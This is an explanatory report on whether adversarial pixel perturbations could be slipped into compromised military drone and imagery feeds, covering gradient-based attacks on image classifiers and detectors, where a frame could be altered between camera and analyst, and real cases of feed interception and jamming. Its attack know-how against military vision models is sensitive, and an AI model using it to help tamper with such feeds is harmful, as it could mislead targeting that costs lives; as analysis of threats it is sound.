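# Small digital perturbations in compromised drone and sensor feeds

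## What is a small digital perturbation, and why do critics doubt attackers can use one?

A small digital perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, kept within a fixed size limit and chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers have studied such changes since about 2013, mostly on still photographs in the laboratory. Critics have replied for nearly as long that real attackers can seldom make them. Someone who wants to fool a surveillance camera can paint a truck or cover it with a net, but adjusting every pixel of the camera's output by a few units requires access to the equipment that carries the picture. The main exception is an intruder who has already broken into a drone's video link, a sensor network or a system that analyses imagery. That intruder may be able to change the pixels at will, so it is unclear why they would change them only a little.

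### How a few grey levels change a model's answer

Two kinds of model matter for this sort of imagery. An image classifier assigns one label, such as "truck" or "ship", to a whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels each box. A classifier can only get the label wrong, but a detector can also miss an object, put the box in the wrong place or box a patch of empty ground. An army hiding a vehicle wants the detector to miss it.

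For either model the picture is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour picture has three such numbers per pixel. The steps on this scale are grey levels. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model's output is far from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. An attacker runs the same calculation on the picture. The parameters stay fixed, and the gradient now gives, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Written out, the attacker tries to

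maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original picture, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the list of changes, one for each pixel value. The double bars denote a norm, a single number for the size of the whole list, and ε is the norm bound, the most that this number may be. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred these rules from well over fifty papers, many of which never spell them out.

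The most common norm is the largest change to any one value. With a limit of 8 grey levels, a pixel of value 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The same limit applies to every other pixel, but a pixel at 3 can only end between 0 and 11 because the scale stops at 0. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8 out of 255 as the typical limit in earlier work on images, and *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) still calls this kind of bounded change the "field-standard threat model".

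Shifting one pixel by eight levels does almost nothing. But a colour picture 224 pixels on a side contains about 150,000 numbers, and the attacker chooses the direction of each shift so that they all move the loss in the same direction. The total change in the loss is approximately ε, the size of each shift, multiplied by the sum of the gradient's absolute values over the whole picture. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out because its shifts aren't coordinated.

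*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this reasoning into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. In the field's best-known picture, which comes from that paper, the classifier GoogLeNet labels a panda a "gibbon" after a change no larger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. Later attacks take many small steps. The one in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) moves each pixel one level at a time and pulls back any value that passes the limit; for a limit of 8, it takes ten steps. In the same paper, even the one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy on 50,000 photographs at the smallest limits tested.

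### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model to compute that gradient. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and black-box otherwise. Papers use "black-box" loosely, and some let the attacker send the model test pictures and see its answers. A black-box attacker usually trains a substitute model and attacks that instead, relying on the fact that a picture that fools one model is likely to fool another, which Goodfellow (2018) describes as transfer in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*.

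In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the research organisation RAND trained a small classifier to 73 percent accuracy on tiny pictures of ten everyday objects, then attacked it with varying amounts of inside information. With a perfect copy of the model, the attack cut accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker with neither the training data nor the right model design still cut it to 18 percent. The difference was surprisingly small, and the RAND team suspected that their simple data set made it too easy to build a good substitute model. Commercial systems seem to be harder targets. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested black-box methods directly on cloud image services and found them less effective than the published success rates, some above 95 percent, would suggest.

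Video poses a further difficulty because an ordinary attack has to solve a new problem for each image. A universal perturbation avoids this by using one precomputed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns for six classifiers from 10,000 pictures, with a limit of 10 grey levels, and tested them on 50,000 other pictures. Between 78 and 94 percent of those pictures changed label, depending on the classifier. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed the label of more than half the pictures on each of the other five. These classifiers are a decade old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The practical advantage remains, however, because once the pattern exists, altering another frame takes only an addition.

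### Who would need the change to be invisible?

So far we have taken the norm bound as given, but Gilmer and colleagues asked where it came from. They sorted attackers into five cases according to the action space, their term for what an attacker is free to submit to the model.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A picture the attacker did not choose, with changes no person can detect | None found |
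| Content-preserving perturbation | A picture the attacker did not choose, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, or malware that must still run |
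| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The empty cell in the first row is their main finding. They looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They also examined the scenarios that other papers had offered as motivation, and in most of them a cruder method worked better. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to beat a traffic camera can buy a spray meant to overexpose the photograph of the plate.

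Gilmer and colleagues granted that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny, and that the attacker may get to use it for longer before anyone detects it. They treated these as advantages rather than requirements, because an attacker who cannot manage an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one. That distinction is fair, but the five scenarios they took from the literature all involve things the attacker presents to the system from outside: a road sign, a piece of malware, a face, a licence plate and a cheque. None involves altering the victim's own data on its way to the model. They allowed that a realistic case might turn up later, and a compromised drone or sensor feed is a plausible candidate.

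### What the norm bound measures

The bound is a poor measure of whether a change is too small to see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel. Suppose a dark roof at 40 grey levels borders bright sand at 200. After the shift, pixels along that edge have changed by 160 levels, twenty times the customary limit, yet hardly any viewer would notice. The bound can also allow visible changes. Among pictures at exactly the same mathematical distance from an original, some look plainly wrong and others take a long time to tell apart from it. Visibility depends on how long the observer has and whether they have any motive to look for differences, and the formula includes neither. An intruder who wanted only to avoid human notice would therefore have no particular reason to respect a norm bound, since many changes outside it are just as hard to see.

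Researchers adopted the bound on perturbation size for a practical reason. To test a model on altered pictures, they must know the right answer for each, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the alteration is small enough, the original label still holds. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" and is one of Gilmer's co-authors, called this kind of test a toy game, valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and "not a current, applied security problem".

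Defenders of research on small perturbations mostly accept this criticism. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but argued that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Rando and colleagues similarly treat resistance to bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for security, and they report that even this problem remains largely unsolved. Both sides therefore largely agree that the models are fragile, but disagree about whether an attacker would choose to exploit that fragility in this way, given their other options.

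### Changing the object, changing the data

An attacker can make an adversarial change physically, by altering something the camera will record, such as a vehicle's paint, or digitally, by altering the data. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that all earlier work on fooling neural networks had assumed the digital route, with the attacker feeding numbers directly to the model. They also noted that an attacker working through a camera cannot count on controlling individual pixels. Distance, angle, lighting, lens and sensor all affect the recorded image.

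Some small perturbations still work after being printed. When Kurakin's team photographed printouts of their altered pictures with a phone, the classifier still got a large fraction wrong. They took the photographs indoors, with the phone held roughly straight on. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that the effect would not hold as a car's distance and angle to an object changed, even with a limit of 51 grey levels, which is far from subtle.

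The RAND team ran a comparison closer to military use, filming a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet and trying to hide it with adversarial patches. These are conspicuous printed patterns, so they are not small perturbations in the sense used above. Patches inserted digitally into the image data cut detection to nearly zero on all three of the team's models. Printed patches in the desert disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic surveillance distances. The attacker in these trials knew the target models completely, so the difference can be explained by how the patches were delivered rather than by a lack of knowledge.

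An attacker who alters a feed digitally doesn't have to deal with optics but does need access to the feed. A feed is the stream of video, still images or other sensor data on its way from a sensor to a model or a person. An intruder with read access can watch or copy it, but a perturbation of any size requires write access, the ability to change what the receiver gets. Laboratory papers tend not to address how an attacker would get write access. Carlini and colleagues describe direct control of the pixels as a common and often unstated assumption. More recent work is stricter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of threats to AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says that researchers who claim an attack should specify the point of access, the read or write permission and the size of the perturbation.

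Much of the critics' case rests on how rarely outsiders have such access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that every major kind of attack in the literature was relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses industry case studies to argue that simple tactics are enough for actual attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that detects intrusions in computer networks, repeats Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software.

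None of this addresses an intruder who is already inside the network. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor, and they left digital delivery out of their assessment because it requires a cyberattack. Their conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies therefore covers only physical delivery. They briefly noted that an adversary inside the network could manipulate data subtly while keeping its foothold, and could also launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues further that for someone with cyber access, ordinary attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder who can already write to the feed might be able to replace the whole picture, so it is unclear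 whether they would have any reason to stay within a norm bound.

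## Where between the camera and the analyst could an intruder alter the picture?

An intruder could alter the picture at almost any point after light reaches the sensor, but the change affects only the models and people that receive the frame afterwards. For example, someone who breaks into a ground station may mislead the detector running there but cannot mislead a model on the drone, which has already read the frame from the camera.

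### The path of one frame

When a surveillance drone films a truck on a road, its camera's sensor turns light into voltages, and the camera's electronics turn the voltages into numbers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists 1080p at 30 or 60 frames per second among the usual formats for drone video. A 1080p frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, so a colour frame contains about 6.2 million numbers. To change them at this stage, an intruder would need control of the camera's own electronics or software.

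The frame then passes to the drone's computer, still as a plain grid of numbers. The computer may steady the picture, and on some drones it also runs an on-board model that reads the camera directly. To alter the frame here, an intruder would need hostile software on the drone. The changes would reach the on-board model only if that software got the frame before the model did.

At 30 frames per second, the raw video is about 1.5 gigabits per second, far more than most drone links can carry. An encoder compresses it to a few megabits per second, usually with H.264 or H.265. The encoder stores a complete picture only now and then, and describes the frames in between by how blocks of the picture have moved and changed. It also discards fine variations in brightness, so a pattern of a few grey levels may not survive intact. An intruder who controlled the encoder could add a pattern just before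 compression. An intruder who wanted to edit the video later would have to decompress it, change it and compress it again.

The encoder's output also carries metadata such as the time and the camera's position. ImpleoTV's *STANAG 4609 ISR video* (2025), a vendor's guide to the NATO video format, explains that many surveillance systems tie each latitude and longitude to an exact frame so that mapping tools can plot what the camera covers. An intruder who edits only pixel values can leave the metadata unchanged but must keep the edited frames synchronized with it.

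The frame then travels over a radio or satellite link, either as packets of data, often encrypted, or, on many cheap drones, as an analogue signal. To alter the picture on the link, an intruder would have to get the receiver to accept something other than what the drone sent. A computer at the ground station decodes the video, shows it to the crew and forwards it, so an intruder there could alter the copy on the crew's screens, the copy being forwarded, or both.

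After the ground station, the frame is held on servers as files and streams. Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, described this stage to Congress as deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and government. The agency is placing regional processing hubs closer to the fighting. One of its web services, which over 400,000 people can access, delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025. An intruder with write access to such a store could alter a file before anyone opened it, without having to work quickly.

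Finally, software decompresses the frame, resizes it to the dimensions the analysis model expects and passes it to the model as a grid of numbers. An intruder at this point could set every number exactly. The analyst then sees the picture with the model's boxes drawn on it, or just a list of detections. An intruder who could alter that display might delete the box around a truck without changing the pixels.

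Altering one frame of a video would seldom be enough. *Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB)*, the NGA web page of the body that sets video standards for the US military and NATO, defines motion imagery as a sequence in which each picture visibly overlaps the one before. If the detector misses the truck in one frame, it may detect it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Hiding the truck for a minute could mean altering 1,800 frames.

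### An alteration travels only downstream

The table lists the recipients of an altered frame, assuming the drone has an on-board model and the ground station forwards its video to a central detector.

| Where the intruder alters the frame | On-board model | Drone crew | Central detector | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder, or radio or satellite link | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
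| Distribution network | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Input to the central detector | No | No | Yes | Only if the analyst views the same copy |

The feed can also branch, with one copy going to the detector and another to the analyst. A small perturbation is easiest to deliver at the detector's input, where no compression or resizing remains to disturb it. But if the analyst views a separate copy, nobody will see the altered one, so the intruder doesn't need to keep the change invisible. If the intruder alters the frame before the feed branches, the altered frame reaches both people and models. People are less likely to notice a small change, but the change has to survive any later processing.

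On-board models put a firmer limit on what an intruder in the link or the network can do. Many drones in the war in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots steer by live video. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone that can finish its attack without the pilot. In the footage, the drone loses its signal several times. About a minute in, it locks on to a target, the message on the pilot's screen changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. Until the lock, the pilot depends on the transmitted picture, and an altered picture might lead them to the wrong vehicle. After the lock, the drone steers by its own camera, so an intruder on the video link can change only what the pilot sees.

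Some Russian Molniya drones appear to have no link at all. In August 2026 The New York Times reported on a 6 July strike that killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in Molniya wreckage, but no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, where the on-board model picks the exact target, such as a propane tank. This account comes largely from one side in the war, although the newspaper's reporters saw two wrecked drones and photographed the computers.

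A drone like this has no outgoing feed for an intruder to break into. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code, which they said showed the kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. A defender who also recovered the model's parameters would know enough for a white-box attack but have no digital way to deliver it, and would have to go back to painting or covering the tanks. Someone who tampered with the computer before launch could alter the camera frames, but might find it simpler to change the drone's course or list of targets.

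How much this limits the case depends on how common such weapons become. Meduza notes that until now armies have used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the same family of computers in several types of Russian strike weapons.

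Satellites are moving in the same direction. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, announced in May that it is applying AI on the spacecraft for processing and real-time recognition (NRO 2026). Pierson argues in *Sensing the Threat* for requiring this, partly because satellites would then have less data to send down. If a satellite sent only a list of detections, an intruder on the downlink would have no pixels to perturb, but could try to edit the list.

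### Watching a feed is much easier than editing it

Reports of "intercepted" or "hacked" video can refer to very different degrees of control. The lowest is read access, which is common at the front in Ukraine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (2025) describes a detector that picks up an FPV drone's analogue video and shows its user what the drone's operator sees in real time. A newer Ukrainian receiver, which weighs about 280 grams, works because many Russian drones broadcast their video unprotected (Сизов, 2026, *Новий кишеньковий гаджет України спрямовує камери російських дронів проти них самих*). The footage of the Ukrainian drone locking on to its target reportedly came from a Russian intercept, so both sides do this. Intercepting video doesn't change the picture, but it could help someone planning to change it, because the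 recorded frames are good material for training a substitute model or computing a universal perturbation.

Jamming overwhelms the signal with noise, so the receiver gets a broken picture or none, and the jammer can't choose what appears instead. An intruder who seizes the channel controls what the receiver shows, because it accepts their transmission in place of the drone's. This allows replacement, which means substituting false, old or edited imagery, with no limit on the size of the change.

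To add a small perturbation, an intruder has to get each true frame, change chosen pixels by chosen amounts, and send the altered frame on in time, while blocking the original. In live video at 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds.

Small perturbations would be very hard to add over an analogue radio link, because the picture has no pixels during transmission. The drone sends each line of the picture as a continuously varying signal, and equipment on the ground divides the line into pixels using its own clock. With the timing of PAL, a common analogue television standard, and the usual 720 samples per line, one pixel lasts about 74 billionths of a second, in which time radio waves travel 22 metres. A pattern broadcast from a separate transmitter would therefore shift across the picture by about a pixel each time the drone moved 22 metres towards or away from the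 receiver, unless the intruder kept correcting for the movement. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a second.

A worse problem is that analogue FPV video generally uses frequency modulation (FM), and an FM receiver tends to follow the stronger of two signals and suppress the weaker, rather than adding them together. A pattern sent on a weaker signal would mostly disappear, and one sent on a stronger signal would take over the whole picture. An intruder could instead record the video, add the pattern and rebroadcast everything at higher power. The pattern would then stay in place relative to the scene, but the receiver would still divide the picture into pixels slightly different from the intruder's, and radio noise would randomly change their brightness. An intruder able to do all this could more easily replace the whole picture.

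On a digital link the pixels have definite positions again, but compression and encryption hide them. An intruder who flips bits in transit will probably corrupt a block of the picture or make the receiver discard the packet, particularly where the link also authenticates its data. Сизов cites a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, that digital video may one day replace analogue and leave the pocket receivers unable to show the picture. Intruders on the radio link would then be unable even to watch the video.

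Most of these difficulties disappear inside a network, where software decodes every frame into the same pixel grid. An intruder who controls that software can hold a frame back, alter it and send it on. Small perturbations are therefore mostly a concern with compromised computers, and much less with radio links.

### Who looks at the picture first

Whether a person ever examines an altered frame depends on how an organisation divides the work. Zhang and colleagues imagined a near future in which people can analyse only a small share of the incoming feeds, so AI screens everything and people review what it detects. Reviewers would then check false detections but not a truck the model missed, so an intruder who wants to hide the truck would need to fool only the model.

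US practice in 2026 falls some way short of this. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, wrote using information up to January that American analysts still mostly scan imagery by hand and treat automation as advisory. She recommended making machine-first detection the default. The agency's leaders emphasise what they have already automated. Markham told Congress in March that automated tools do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. He also said that NGA Maven, the agency's object-detection programme, has more than 30,000 active users and has cut the time to find objects by up to 80 percent in some cases. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, testified as NGA's director that analysts use such tools to detect objects automatically and triage imagery quickly.

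Pierson was arguing for faster adoption, and the officials were presenting their agency to the committees that oversee it, so each had a reason to slant their account. The accounts are still compatible, because if tools do 30 percent of the basic work, people do most of it. The tools' share surely varies a lot between missions.

Some products already reach their readers without going through an analyst. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that NGA had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence that no person has worked on. Bredenkamp has since said that people remain involved in the most important decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

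People and models can also watch at the same time. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which most US surveillance was pointed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. An intruder trying to hide a vehicle from this kind of operation would need the people to miss it too. Planting a false detection might be easier if the people were busy and inclined to trust the model.

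Commanders may have little time to check. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges many data streams for commanders, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran conflict, or about 340 a day. Bredenkamp expects NGA's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, so the share of images that nobody opens unless a model flags them will probably grow.

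## Have adversaries got into military video and imagery feeds?

Adversaries have watched military video many times since the 1990s, and soldiers on both sides in Ukraine now carry receivers built to pick it up. Reports that anyone altered the video are rare. Those from Ukraine come from Russian sources, rest on weak evidence and describe replacing the whole image. There is no well-known case of a small perturbation in a working military feed.

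| Incident | What the adversary achieved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah and Israeli drones, 1997 | Reading | Emerged years later |
| Iraqi insurgents and US Predators, 2008–09 | Reading | Pentagon confirmed it |
| Britain, the US and Israeli drones, 2008–10 | Reading | Leaked documents |
| Pocket receivers in Ukraine, 2025–26 | Reading | Makers and soldiers on both sides |
| Russian jammers in Ukraine | Jamming | Field visits, Ukrainian specialists |
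| False commands to Russian drones | Control of the aircraft, not the picture | A Ukrainian officer |
| Dancing Obama, 2024 | Replacement, if true | One Russian Telegram channel |
| Russian "curtains", 2026 | Replacement claimed, probably jamming | One Russian soldier |
| Handala and FBI drones, 2026 | Reading claimed | Disputed |
| Cameras on Royal Navy drones, 2026 | No access to imagery shown | Navy's own security check |

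### Open video from American drones

In December 2008 US forces in Iraq found recorded drone video on a laptop taken from a Shiite militant. They found more laptops in the summer of 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Military Predator video intercepted by Iraqis* (2009). The video came from Predators, American drones that can carry missiles. Some Predators sent their video over an unprotected link. Gorman, Dreazen and Cole (2009), in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*, reported that the militants captured it with programs such as SkyGrabber, sold online for $25.95. The militants had received a signal that the drones were already broadcasting, so the word "hack" was too strong, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* pointed out.

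Even so, the video could show them which roads and buildings the Americans were watching. Military officials said they had no indication that insurgents in Iraq or Afghanistan had ever taken control of an aircraft or altered the video, according to CBS News' *Mullen*.

In 2004 and 2005, members of the U.S. Joint Staff discussed whether Russia or China might intercept drone video, doctor it and pass it on to commanders in the field. One officer described the fear that a commander would see nothing on a feed and then have an enemy tank brigade "come roaring into your command post". The officers' superiors were more concerned with roadside bombs and largely dismissed the idea, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*.

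This is close to the attack this report covers, except that the officers imagined a person watching the screen. Changing each pixel by a few grey levels would have left the tanks visible to the commander. To fool that commander, an enemy would have had to edit the tanks out of the video or play old footage of empty ground. A small perturbation could have hidden the brigade only if the commander had relied on a model to find it.

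An Air Force presentation in October 1999 noted that the Predator drone was designed to work with unencrypted links, and in 2002 a British hobbyist scanning satellite signals at home came across NATO video from Kosovo. The Pentagon began encrypting the video from some aircraft only in 2009. The video was therefore open to interception for at least ten years, and the known intruders only watched it. One explanation is that watching took only a receiver and cheap software, while altering the video would have meant transmitting a signal and getting American equipment to accept it.

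### Scrambled video from Israeli drones

In 1997 Hezbollah killed 12 Israeli commandos in an ambush in Lebanon, which it had planned with the help of unencrypted video intercepted from Israeli drones. When this came out years later, the Israeli military and its suppliers worked hard to encrypt their links.

British and American intelligence agencies have intercepted video from Israeli drones. The Intercept's *Israeli Drone Feeds Hacked By British and American Intelligence* (2016) describes a programme called Anarchist, which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran from a mountaintop in Cyprus with its American counterpart, the NSA. The article draws on files from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, including 20 stills that analysts took from intercepted video between February 2009 and June 2010. Several appear to show drones carrying missiles.

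Many of the signals were scrambled by a method similar to the one that protects subscription television. The analysts unscrambled them with AntiSky, a free program that reconstructs the picture by brute force. The scrambled feed was analogue, and the University of Cambridge's *Israeli UAV descrambling with AntiSky* explains that drones commonly kept analogue video because it has very little delay.

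According to GCHQ's training manual for the programme, unscrambling video in near real time took considerable computing power, while unscrambling single frames took little effort. A single frame was usually enough for the analysts, who mainly wanted to know which signal belonged to which aircraft. Anyone perturbing the feed would have had to unscramble every frame as it arrived, then get the Israeli ground station to accept the altered version. Today's much faster computers would make the unscrambling easier, but getting the station to accept altered frames would be just as hard. The Intercept reports no attempt to alter the feed.

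### Pocket receivers in Ukraine

Devices that intercept drone video are now sold ready-made in Ukraine. One of them, the Chuika 3.0 detector, was among the most popular items on the Ukrainian military's online marketplace in May 2025, Ukrainska Pravda reported. The table gives the makers' own figures, from that report, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops D·Vision SDR RF Analyzer That Intercepts Drone Video* (2026), InternetUA's *Російські "Молнії" більше не сховаються* (2026) and an article by Khomenko for UNITED24 Media. The Russian entry is a soldier's description in Sputnik's *New Handheld Device Lets Russian Troops Hack Ukrainian FPV Drone Feeds* (2026).

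| Receiver | Side | Frequencies | Range for analogue video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuika 3.0 | Ukraine | Three bands, with 6–8.8 GHz being added since August 2026 | Up to 4 km |
| Vydun 7.5 | Ukraine | Up to 7.5 GHz | Up to 4 km |
| SENSE-4 | Ukraine | Up to 8.2 GHz | Not given |
| D-Vision SDR | Ukraine | 500 MHz–8.7 GHz | Up to 10 km below 6 GHz, 3.5–5 km above |
| Unnamed handheld | Russia | 5.8 GHz | Not given |

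Larger systems also intercept drone video. The maker of Azimuth, a Ukrainian drone detector, says it now has a window showing the enemy pilot's view, which lets its crew estimate where the drone is going and when it will arrive (Haladei, 2025, *Ukrainian Azimuth drone detection system learns to intercept video from Russian UAVs*). The maker of Providence, another detector, advertises a 30-kilometre range for tracking drones (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s New Drone Scanner Lets Operators Watch Russian FPV Video Feeds*). Russia's state arms group Rostec announced a portable interceptor, Ogonyok, meant to give people time to get away (Defense Mirror, 2025, *Russian Firm Develops Device to Intercept Drone Video Signals*).

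All of these devices only receive signals, though the headlines often suggest more. Livingstone (2026), in *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time*, writes that the D-Vision can "co-opt" Russian video. The Russian state broadcaster went further, reporting in the headline of Vesti's *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА* (2026) that a soldier had penetrated a Ukrainian drone's system. But the war correspondent it quotes describes read access, saying that the soldier became an "invisible virtual passenger" who saw what the drone saw.

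Both armies know that the enemy can watch unencrypted analogue video, but they keep using it because it is cheap and fast. Schwennesen, who visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, reports in *Eyewitness to war* that a delay of 20 rather than 100 milliseconds can decide whether a front-line attack succeeds. The two sides change frequency instead of encrypting. Russia's newer Molniya drones moved to 4.1–4.5 GHz in June 2026, and Ukrainian units have gone above 7 GHz, so makers keep widening the bands their receivers cover.

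The move to digital video will end much of this interception. The D-Vision can detect the digital signal of a DJI Mavic, a common Chinese-made quadcopter, at up to 2.5 kilometres but cannot decode it. Russia is now fitting digital transmitters to the Molniya, and Ukraine's analogue detectors will no longer work against it once the change is complete, according to *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video* (Mukhina, 2026). Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable and send no radio signal. Schwennesen expects analogue video to dominate at the front for some time, with digital video spreading first among long-range drones.

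### Jamming and false commands

Russian units mostly jam Ukrainian drones' video feeds with noise when they interfere with them. Schwennesen names three jammers, Silok, Zerkaltse and Cheburashka, which search a wide range of frequencies from high ground well behind the front. A Ukrainian engineer told him that Russia wants to blind the pilot with "snow", not to seize the drone. In August 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, published the first evidence of such jammers on Russia's long-range Shahed drones (UNN's *росіяни встановили РЕБ на Shahed-136 для боротьби з FPV-каналами*). These are presumably meant to blind the pilots of interceptor drones.

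Some units take over the channel that carries commands to the drone. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret says his soldiers pose as the operator and send Russian drones false commands. For a time they used a reconnect command that made the drone drop its own controller, fail to find it again and fall to the ground. Commands travel up to the drone and video travels down, so forging commands does not give an intruder control over the video.

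A Russian drone operator who has faced takeover attempts gave a similar account in Vesti's *Оператор агрокоптера рассказал, как борется с попытками перехвата БПЛА* (2026). He said that during these attempts his picture disappears or the drone flies to the wrong place. He did not mention seeing a false picture.

### Claims of a replaced picture

The clearest claim of altered content dates from August 2024. The Russian news site www1.ru (2024) relayed a report from the Telegram channel Oboronka about a device that overrides an FPV drone's video channel with an amplified signal. According to the report, Russian troops had tested the device, and pilots saw Barack Obama dancing, a Russian memorial procession or a speech by Vladimir Putin instead of the camera's view. The pilot then lost control and the drone fell. The troops reportedly brought down five drones during testing, using a prototype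 that heated up immediately and needed time to cool.

The physics is plausible for analogue FM video, but the evidence is weak, since it comes from one channel on one side of the war and the article quotes no Ukrainian pilot. If the story is true, the attackers had write access to a military feed and used it crudely. They had nothing to gain from subtlety, because although the pilot would know immediately that something was wrong, the drone would already be falling.

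A second claim followed in July 2026. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Боец Питон* (2026) quotes a Russian artillery scout, call sign Python, who told the state news agency TASS that units at the front were receiving "curtains" (*shtory* in Russian). He said that these replace the picture Ukrainian pilots see, so their drones drift off course and don't reach their targets. But *Shtora* is also the name of the family of jammers that Schwennesen describes, which includes Silok. In 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*, Beskrestnov also discusses Silok as a means of suppressing video. Python was probably describing a screen full of static caused by jamming, although he may have meant a newer device.

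Edited war footage is easy to find outside military feeds. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian sources who publish AI-altered videos to claim ground that Russian forces have not taken. These sources need no access to anyone's network, because they post the videos directly to the public. Similarly, a forged satellite image that a government or a blogger publishes is propaganda, and doesn't show whether anyone can edit the files in another country's archive.

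### An American claim and a British camera

In June 2026 Handala, a hacker group linked to Iran, said it had had access "for months" to everything recorded by the FBI's FPV drones, and threatened the football World Cup. It claimed only to have watched the feeds, not to have altered them. It published photographs and footage as proof, but the SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremist groups, disputed that the material came from hacked drones, according to AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*. SITE traced one video to a software company's promotion from December 2024, which showed a US police department surveying tornado damage. Handala may still have had access, but the reused video leaves much less reason to believe it.

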